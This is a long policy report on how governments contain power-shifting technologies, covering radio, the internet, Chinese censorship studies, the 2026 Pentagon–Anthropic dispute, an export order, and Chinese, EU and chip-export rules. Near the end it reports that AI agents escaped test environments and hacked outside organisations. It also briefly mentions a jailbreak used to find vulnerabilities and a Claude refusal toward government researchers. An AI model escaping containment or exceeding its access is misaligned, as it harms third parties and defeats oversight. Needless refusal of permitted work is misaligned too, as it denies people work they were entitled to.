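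In December 1916 the Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to buy every commercial radio station within two years and to license no new ones. He wanted to stop stations from interfering with each other, and he wanted the government to own them before there was any sign of war. The Marconi company replied that the government would stifle invention by competing with the firms it regulated. The company also opposed a limit on foreign shareholders, and its general manager avoided saying how much of its stock foreigners held.

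The war gave Daniels control of the stations before Congress had decided. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, dated 30 March 1917, Daniels (1917) called it "an urgent military necessity" to operate the private stations that the military could use and close any that could interfere. On 7 April, the day after the United States declared war, the Navy took control of all of them. According to the magazine Radio Broadcast, it then bought so many that the government owned practically every American shore station except Marconi's high-power ones for ocean traffic.

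Daniels had made these purchases without Congress's consent. When he asked Congress in December 1918 to make the Navy's control permanent, a Pennsylvania congressman accused him of forcing a monopoly on the government. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses. On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill, and that July President Wilson approved returning the stations to their owners on 1 March 1920.

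The telephone system has a similar history. In *The Wires Go to War*, Janson and Yoo write that the US federal government took it over for one year from 31 July 1918, and that almost every other country put its telephones under government ownership. Those governments often had motives other than containment, such as protecting postal and telegraph revenue, but testing the containment claim only on the United States will probably underestimate the extent of state control.

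Naval officials other than Daniels now backed a strong private company under American control. Macmillan's *Regulating a New Medium* describes how opposition to a government monopoly led to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). General Electric set up RCA in 1919 to take over American Marconi's business. Congress and the Navy could agree on ending a British company's control of radio, though they disagreed about taking it from American owners.

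In February 1927, after broadcasters had begun to interfere with each other's signals, Congress required every station to have a licence and barred foreigners from holding one. The licences mainly served to prevent interference, so only the ban on foreign owners clearly counts as containment. Even so, the government now decided who could broadcast, although it had earlier refused to own radio.

### How the internet became private

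American governments have often paid to start a communications technology and then tried to end public ownership as soon as possible. Arno Press' *Documents in American Telecommunications Policy* (1977) gives Morse's first telegraph line as an example. The internet also began with public money. The National Science Foundation paid for a backbone, the long-distance network connecting universities and smaller networks, and kept most commercial traffic off it. In April 1995 the foundation shut the backbone down, leaving commercial networks to carry the traffic.

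In December 1992, Vice President-elect Al Gore said that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then transfer them to private industry. By July 1997, the White House was crediting the internet's growth to private leadership. Simon, writing in the Wilson Quarterly, calls this change an "extraordinary turnabout".

Congress protected internet companies in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy was responsible for its users' posts, partly because it removed some of them, so a company could reduce its risk by removing nothing. Under Section 230, a restaurant libelled in an online review can sue the reviewer but generally not the website, and the website can delete some reviews without being treated as the publisher of the rest.

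Other parts of the same Act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck those parts down in Reno v. ACLU because they would have suppressed a lot of speech that adults had a right to. The government pointed to the rules for broadcasters, but the Court replied that the internet had no shortage comparable to that of broadcast frequencies. The Act was a serious attempt to regulate the internet, but it was meant to protect children and had little to do with who held power.

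Days later the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said innovation would arise in a market, "not in an environment that operates as a regulated industry". Ira Magaziner, the adviser who led the work across 18 agencies, called it a commitment by government not to act, according to the law firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). President Clinton ordered the heads of federal agencies to follow the framework's principles (White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997)).

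Companies that owned the wires still faced many rules. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* counts more than 100 rulemakings and other actions by the Federal Communications Commission to carry out the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which included Section 230.

### Why officials left it to companies

Officials most often gave economic growth as their reason. *Electronic commerce* reports that Clinton said the internet had "explosive potential for prosperity" and should be a global free-trade zone. By then private investment was also paying for most of the expansion, so a federal building programme could add less than in 1992.

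The White House also said that "a strong motivation" for the Framework was to pre-empt harmful government action, including by other countries, before it took root. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, called for a global consensus by the end of 1999, and in November 1998 the United States and Australia jointly endorsed a "light touch" where regulation was necessary (White House (1998)). American companies led the industry, so open markets abroad suited the United States, whereas the British cotton manufacturers of 1800 had feared competition from foreign mills.

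The same administration was also restricting exports of strong encryption, so a general faith in markets can't explain its choice. Online shops and discussion boards didn't threaten any agency's work the way encryption threatened the NSA's, and no internet company in 1997 looked able to challenge the state.

US officials expected the internet to shift power abroad. In March 2000, President Clinton said that China's attempts to control it were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. If he was right, spreading the technology would weaken an authoritarian rival more than withholding it would.

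Almost thirty years after the backbone closed, Congress did restrict who could own an internet service. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. As with Marconi, the owner was foreign, and members of Congress feared what another government might do with the company.

### What Chinese censors removed

China's government wanted the internet for economic growth and promoted it widely, but it also built the largest censorship system in the world. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, describe three stages:

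- The "Great Firewall" blocks whole foreign sites such as Facebook, leaving the market to Chinese equivalents.
- Automatic filters stop posts that contain banned words. Users get round them with puns and lookalike characters.
- Human censors read what gets through and delete some of it.

The government leaves much of the censorship to the companies, which it can fine or shut down. A single site may employ up to 1,000 censors.

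King and colleagues wanted to know what the human censors were looking for. In the first half of 2011, their software collected posts from 1,382 sites before the censors could reach them, then repeatedly checked which had disappeared. They chose 85 topics of high, medium and low political sensitivity, gathered 3,674,698 posts, and randomly selected 127,283 of them for further analysis.

They compared two explanations. If the government wanted to silence dissent, censors should have deleted criticism of officials and policies more often than other posts. If it feared that people would organise, censors should have deleted posts about protests and similar events, whether or not the writer supported the government. The second explanation fitted the deletions much better. Even scathing criticism did not raise the chance of deletion. After the police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei on 3 April 2011,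 posts about him surged and so did deletions (Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*). King attributes the deletions to the risk of protests.

This study could only include posts that appeared online, so it missed anything the filters had already blocked. People who write about protests may also differ in other ways from people who criticise policy. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, dealt with both problems by writing the posts themselves. Their assistants opened 200 accounts at 100 sites and submitted 1,200 different posts, randomly assigning the types of post to accounts. The researchers also set up their own social media site and hired Chinese firms to equip it with censorship software, which let them see what options a site owner had.

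The experiment gave the same result. Sites routinely published criticism but were much more likely to censor posts that could start collective action, whichever side the writer took (King, in *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*).

These studies are unusually strong evidence of what a government fears, but they describe the early 2010s. In September 2013 China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for a defamatory post that others had shared 500 times, which put critics with large followings at greater risk. Studies of deleted posts also miss what people were too frightened to write. Still, the results are good evidence that the government tried hardest to stop the online activity most likely to threaten its rule. As long as it could stop that activity, it had no need to ban the internet.

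### Ant Group and the platform companies

By 2020 some Chinese internet companies had become powerful. Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the payment app Alipay, which had about a billion users, and had arranged some 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans. In a speech on 24 October, its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation and accused China's banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, raising about $34 billion.

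The government then acted against other platforms. It fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for making merchants sell only through its site. In July, citing data security, it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company had sold shares in New York. A state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary that year, along with a board seat. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. That July regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan, which many investors took to be the end of the campaign.

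Regulators had real reason to worry about financial safety in Ant's case, since banks supplied nearly all the money it lent and would have suffered most of the losses. Regulators elsewhere might also have fined Alibaba for its treatment of merchants. But the timing after Ma's speech, the number of agencies involved and the state's new seat at ByteDance are hard to explain unless the state at least partly wanted to show that company owners answered to the Communist Party. To that extent, the campaign was a form of containment aimed at owners.

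Chinese regulators let Alipay keep running throughout but reduced the founder's control of Ant, whereas American regulators had stopped Libra completely. The Chinese regulators could do this because Ant's offices, staff and customers were mostly in China. In February 2025, President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, when China wanted private companies to invest more and compete with American technology, including AI. China now has separate rules for AI.

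### Answers to the four questions

| | The internet in the United States | The internet in China |
|---|---|---|
| **Did the state try to contain it?** | Hardly. It paid for the early network, handed it to companies and protected them. The law on TikTok's owner is the main exception | Yes, in part. It promoted internet use but controlled content, foreign sites and, from 2020, the largest owners |
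| **Did it control its own population?** | It did not try to limit who could go online or start a service | Mostly, for the uses it feared. Censors deleted posts that might lead to protest, though users got round some filters |
| **Did it deny the technology to rivals?** | No. It urged other countries to open their markets to it | It did not try. It kept foreign platforms out of China but didn't keep the internet from other states |
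| **How long did the result last?** | There was little containment to last. Section 230 has been in force for thirty years | Censorship has continued since the 1990s. The campaign against platforms lasted about three years, but Ma did not regain control of Ant |

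## The United States government and frontier AI companies in 2026

In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Over the following months, American courts struck down part of the blacklisting and upheld the rest, and an export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models for everyone. Anthropic still completed one of the largest share sales in history that November, whereas Ant Group's clash with its government had stopped its share sale. The events of 2026 are the closest thing so far to a test of Thompson's prediction that a government won't let a private company keep the final say over powerful AI.

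### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that officials had cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month review, and had identified no supply chain risk from it before March 2026.

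Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for its ordinary customers. Officials could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

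In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to include similar wording in every AI contract it signed. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he thought the word "lawful" offered too little protection because AI makes possible uses of data that lawmakers never anticipated. For example, an agency could lawfully buy location records for millions of phones. Its staff could never read them all, but an AI could use them to trace each owner's movements. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept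 the limits.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to a supplier restricting the military more than the law did. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Even a cooperative company might answer too slowly during an attack.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the incident "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this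 was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made a more general version of the government's argument. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This argument is more persuasive than accusing Anthropic of hostility, but it applies to every company that sells AI under its own terms.

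### A threat to ban Claude and a threat to commandeer it

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without the limits. That law, passed in 1950, lets the President make companies put defence orders ahead of their other business.

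The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, and the second implied that the military could not do without it. Lin later treated this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The threats also differ as tests of the claim that states reliably contain technologies that shift power, because forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would have given the state some control over the technology, while refusing to buy it would have been an ordinary choice of supplier.

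Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

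An engineering firm might use Claude to design parts for a fighter jet and to plan repairs for a city's buses. If the Pentagon banned Claude only from its own contracts, the firm could still use it for the buses. Under Hegseth's order, the firm would have had to stop using Claude altogether or give up its military work. Anthropic also rents computers from Amazon and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon, so the order might have destroyed Anthropic if officials had enforced it literally.

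The formal designations that followed on 3 March were narrower and concerned military purchasing. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a separate court. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it worried that a global computer industry left military systems open to attack. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a wider range of risks, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under it.

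| | The 2010 law | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might create the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Must the supplier mean harm?** | Yes | No, according to two of the three judges |
| **Decision** | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |
| **Effect in November** | The government may not enforce this designation or the wider ban | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its contracts |

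On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the wider ban and the designation under the older law. She wrote that the ban appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic, according to Tillman's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*.

On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges did not yet decide whether the designation was legal, but compared the harm to each side. They thought Anthropic's losses would be mainly financial, and weighed them against the difficulty of making the military keep "an unwanted vendor" during the war with Iran. They also cited evidence that the publicity had helped Anthropic, whose app had risen to second place in the app store.

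The evidence before Lin undermined the government's first explanation. In a 17 March declaration, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. But once Anthropic has delivered a model, it is a fixed file that the company cannot access on the Pentagon's systems. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it and had not explained why testing would fail to find a problem.

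In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by military contractors. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

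The D.C. Circuit based its ruling the next month on future versions of Claude, each of which Anthropic shapes through training. The judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Whether the company's motives were good did not matter, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public views on AI safety.

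Part of that reasoning would apply to any AI supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in that respect than other models. The majority also relied on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). Lin had given little weight to what seems to be the same incident, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

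The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. Excluding a supplier from military contracts is a plausible response to a dispute over contract terms, as the appeals court held. But the dispute doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop the engineering firm from using Claude to plan bus repairs. Lin's finding of punishment explains that wider order much better.

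Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit ruling because she thought the 2018 law covered deceptive or subversive acts, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.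 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three reversals are weak evidence for that forecast without a count of the rulings that the court let stand.

The California injunction remained in force, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* had reported in August that the government would probably appeal. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors have to remove Claude from military work only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. They may still use it for other customers.

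### OpenAI's similar limits

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it published principles that sound much like Anthropic's, but the government did not blacklist it. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

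This fits poorly with Thompson's prediction, which gives the government as much reason to act against OpenAI as against Anthropic. But contracts with similar wording can give a company very different amounts of control. If a contract forbids surveillance only where existing law already forbids it, or lets the Pentagon decide what counts as directing a weapon, the military has given up almost nothing. OpenAI said in its statement that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", which suggests a weaker claim to the final say. Amodei, who had a competitive motive to criticize OpenAI, called its safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

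Michael has also described Anthropic's limits as broader than the two in the court record. On CNBC on 20 November, he said the company would not allow "battlefield management applications" or "weapons development" (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Either Anthropic's terms restricted more than those two uses, or Michael exaggerated.

The government may have treated the companies differently because it objected to a company having a veto, as Thompson would expect, or because it was punishing the company that had criticised it in public, as Lin found. A company that quietly refused the same contract terms would help separate these explanations, since only the first implies that the government would blacklist it.

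Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company gave officials access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. News reports said the NSA and NASA had begun using it. In May, Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given approved American public-sector cybersecurity teams access to a later version, Mythos 5.2, on a government cloud service. Some organisations that had tried Mythos earlier reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months. Anthropic has not published how serious these were or how many the organisations fixed.

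The Pentagon also used Claude in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed. By September it was moving its classified work to other suppliers and expected to finish by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It could drop Anthropic because it had alternatives. Thompson's choice between submission and destruction omits this option.

### The export order of June 2026

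The Commerce Department went further than the Pentagon by restricting who could use a particular AI model. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had safeguards against dangerous requests, while Anthropic gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed.

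Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model for national security reasons. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. A French engineer in San Francisco therefore lost access just as one in Paris did.

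According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that could let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities helps defenders fix them but also helps attackers break in. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that it had not received a detailed written explanation.

The government had a serious reason to act, but nationality was a poor way to sort safe users from dangerous ones, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The Commerce Department may have chosen an export order mainly because it could issue one quickly, without waiting for Congress to pass a law on dangerous models.

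Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality. Separating them would have been difficult because much of the models' use comes through other companies' software. If an American sales firm had built Fable 5 into a program for its staff in ten countries, Anthropic would see the program's requests but might not know who had typed them. Export rules on encryption had affected American users in a similar way in the 1990s.

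The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. The order had removed the two models from general use at once, because everyone accessed them through Anthropic. England's licensers never managed this with a banned book. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Public-sector teams have to pass a verification programme run by Anthropic before they can use Mythos 5.2. Because the company set this limit itself, it is not state containment, even if it keeps out many of the people the government was worried about.

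### Voluntary tests and binding rules

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of AI models by the NSA. The White House's September accord with AI companies was also voluntary. Neither measure limits who may build or own a frontier model, and a company can withdraw if it dislikes the results.

California and New York have passed binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Both laws resemble ordinary safety regulation more than containment, because they leave companies free to build, own and sell their models.

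Some companies have asked for more supervision than the federal government requires. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote in July that the company supported federal testing of advanced models, perhaps by a centre within the Commerce Department. In October OpenAI told California's governor that it would support mandatory annual external audits and "effective shutdown controls". The following month, California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices. OpenAI called the suit unfair.

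A company may want binding tests because it thinks its products are dangerous, but it may also expect to benefit. Its competitors would face the same costs, and small ones might struggle to pay them. A company that had passed an official test could also hope to avoid a sudden order like the one in June. OpenAI is still asking for far less than London's Stationers' Company got, because compulsory audits would not give any company the sole right to build AI.

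### What full state control would take

If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, the government would have obtained Claude on its own terms while Anthropic kept its owners, staff and other customers. The Act clearly lets officials require a company to fill government orders first, but it is less clear that they can demand a product on terms the company has never offered. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide.

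A President would need authority from Congress, under a new or existing law, to take over a company outright. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ordered him to return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Lin cited that ruling when she considered the limits of Trump's powers.

The government would also have to pay, because the Constitution requires fair compensation for taking private property. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Reports that week gave different figures for its total value, all above $1 trillion. Buying Anthropic would still leave OpenAI, Google and others in private hands, so controlling the whole industry would cost several times more.

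Money and legal authority would secure the computers and the existing models, but not the researchers, who could resign. Much of what they know about training a model is probably not written down, so a government with Anthropic's models but not its staff might have the same problem as the Rhode Island merchants before Samuel Slater arrived. The existing models would work from the first day, but as the D.C. Circuit observed, the military needs new versions too. A secret state project would also lose many foreign employees, because classified work is often restricted to Americans.

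These difficulties are less serious for a government willing to share control. It could leave the staff and owners in place, put an official on the board, and decide who may use the most capable models. This would give officials much of what they want at a small fraction of the price of a full takeover. China's arrangement with ByteDance roughly follows this pattern.

The best reason for full government control is that elected officials answer to voters for how the country uses force, while a company's managers do not. Private ownership also leaves the state dependent on a supplier that may change its mind. But a government that owned the only AI developer would have no alternative if its models fell behind, whereas competition let the Pentagon replace Anthropic in months. To justify nationalisation, officials would probably need to fear something worse than an uncooperative supplier, such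 as a model they considered too dangerous for any company to keep.

### What fits Thompson's prediction

Thompson wrote after the blacklisting began, so the February events he was explaining can't confirm his prediction, but some later events support it. The appeals court let the Pentagon exclude a supplier for insisting on its own limits, whatever its motives. The export order shows that officials would act suddenly against a model they considered dangerous. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used language close to Thompson's when he said that "our military needs full access to Anthropic’s models" (MeriTalk).

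But by late November Anthropic had kept its two limits, and the government had neither destroyed it nor removed Amodei. The company had lost its military contracts, but investors still valued it at more than a trillion dollars. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that contractors who rely on Claude still face legal risk and disruption, so the government did cause real harm.

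Thompson could fairly reply that AI is not yet powerful enough for his argument to fully apply. But officials already considered Mythos important to national security, and most of them responded by trying to use it.

The court record also bears on Thompson's view that law ultimately rests on who has the guns. By August the government had obeyed Lin's injunction for more than five months, although she had no troops to enforce it and the government insisted that national security was at stake. Obeying was fairly easy, because the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under the other law. A court order to keep using a model that officials thought might threaten the state would be a harder test of whether the government obeys the courts.

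### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the state try to contain it?** Yes, but only in places. The export order was containment, and Hegseth's order to military contractors would have been if the courts had allowed it. Replacing Anthropic as a military supplier was mostly a purchasing decision.
2. **Did it control its own population?** Only for a short time. Americans lost two models in June although the order was aimed at foreigners, and they could use other frontier models throughout.
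3. **Did it deny the technology to rivals?** It cut off foreign users of two models but left them the rest. American restrictions on AI chips are a more sustained attempt.
4. **How long did the result last?** The export order lasted 18 days, and Lin blocked Hegseth's wider boycott after 27. Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts was still in force nine months after the dispute broke out.

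## Frontier AI in China, in Europe and between rival states

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other American companies would sell to it on the terms it wanted. Chinese AI companies have not publicly claimed a veto over how their state uses their models, so China's government has concentrated on the models' answers to the public and on where the people who build them may travel. The European Union can now investigate or block any frontier model on its market, but by early December 2026 it had only asked questions. The United States uses its control over advanced chips to slow Chinese developers, though it loosened its restrictions in January and tightened them in November.

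### Chinese rules for chatbots

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must register it with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. The rules forbid content that incites subversion or damages national unity, and they require output to reflect "core socialist values". They don't cover a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China.

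A technical standard from February 2024 tells developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and check that at least 90% of a sample of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of at least 500 questions about things it shouldn't discuss. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every question about politics.

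These rules continue the censorship that King, Pan and Roberts studied, and they contain only one use of AI. They don't stop a company from building a more powerful model. They also work much better on an online service than on an open-weight model, because someone who runs their own copy can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse.

Since 15 July 2026, further rules have covered services that imitate a human personality, such as companion apps. The December 2025 draft required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to undergo a security assessment once they had a million registered users. These rules mostly protect people from becoming dependent on a chatbot, so they are weak evidence that the government fears losing power.

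### Support for companies and travel curbs on their engineers

China's government also pays for AI to spread. It set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025, and some cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. The government had promoted the internet in much the same way while censoring it.

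The government is more restrictive about people. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the government has limited foreign travel by leading AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since earlier in the year. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Separate rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans for reasons including possible breaches of the country's industrial and technological security. The report on the family curbs relies on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

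China has long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies in this way, but it now also restricts private employees because of what they know. These restrictions are a form of containment aimed mainly at the United States. They resemble Britain's old ban on artisans emigrating, although a Chinese border officer can check a name against a list, while British officials often had to rely on an emigrant's oath. A list only covers people the state already considers important, and The Business Times notes that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers.

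The Chinese government also cares who owns AI companies. After the American company Meta bought the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion, the government eventually ordered it to undo the purchase, then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. Yet Chinese companies still publish the weights of strong models, which Americans can download. Restricting ownership while allowing these releases is consistent if officials think the people who can build new models are more valuable than copies of existing ones.

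### The European Union's new powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

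The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The AI Office sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, it can examine a model itself.

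In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Some lawyers argued that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). That reading would let the Commission act against a model not yet on sale in Europe, and the companies might well challenge it in court.

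On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission could use its power to block a model as a means of containment, but its stated concerns are safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). She would have reason to hesitate before enforcing that view, because Europe has no equally capable model of its own and a ban would deprive European businesses of a useful product. President Trump also already accuses the EU of using its technology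 laws against American companies.

### Four years of chip controls

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. This chokepoint is narrower than any that British customs officers could use, and the United States has influence over all three companies.

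The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so fell outside the limits. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) changed how chips were measured and restricted those models too. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) extended the controls to fast memory and more manufacturing equipment.

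In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

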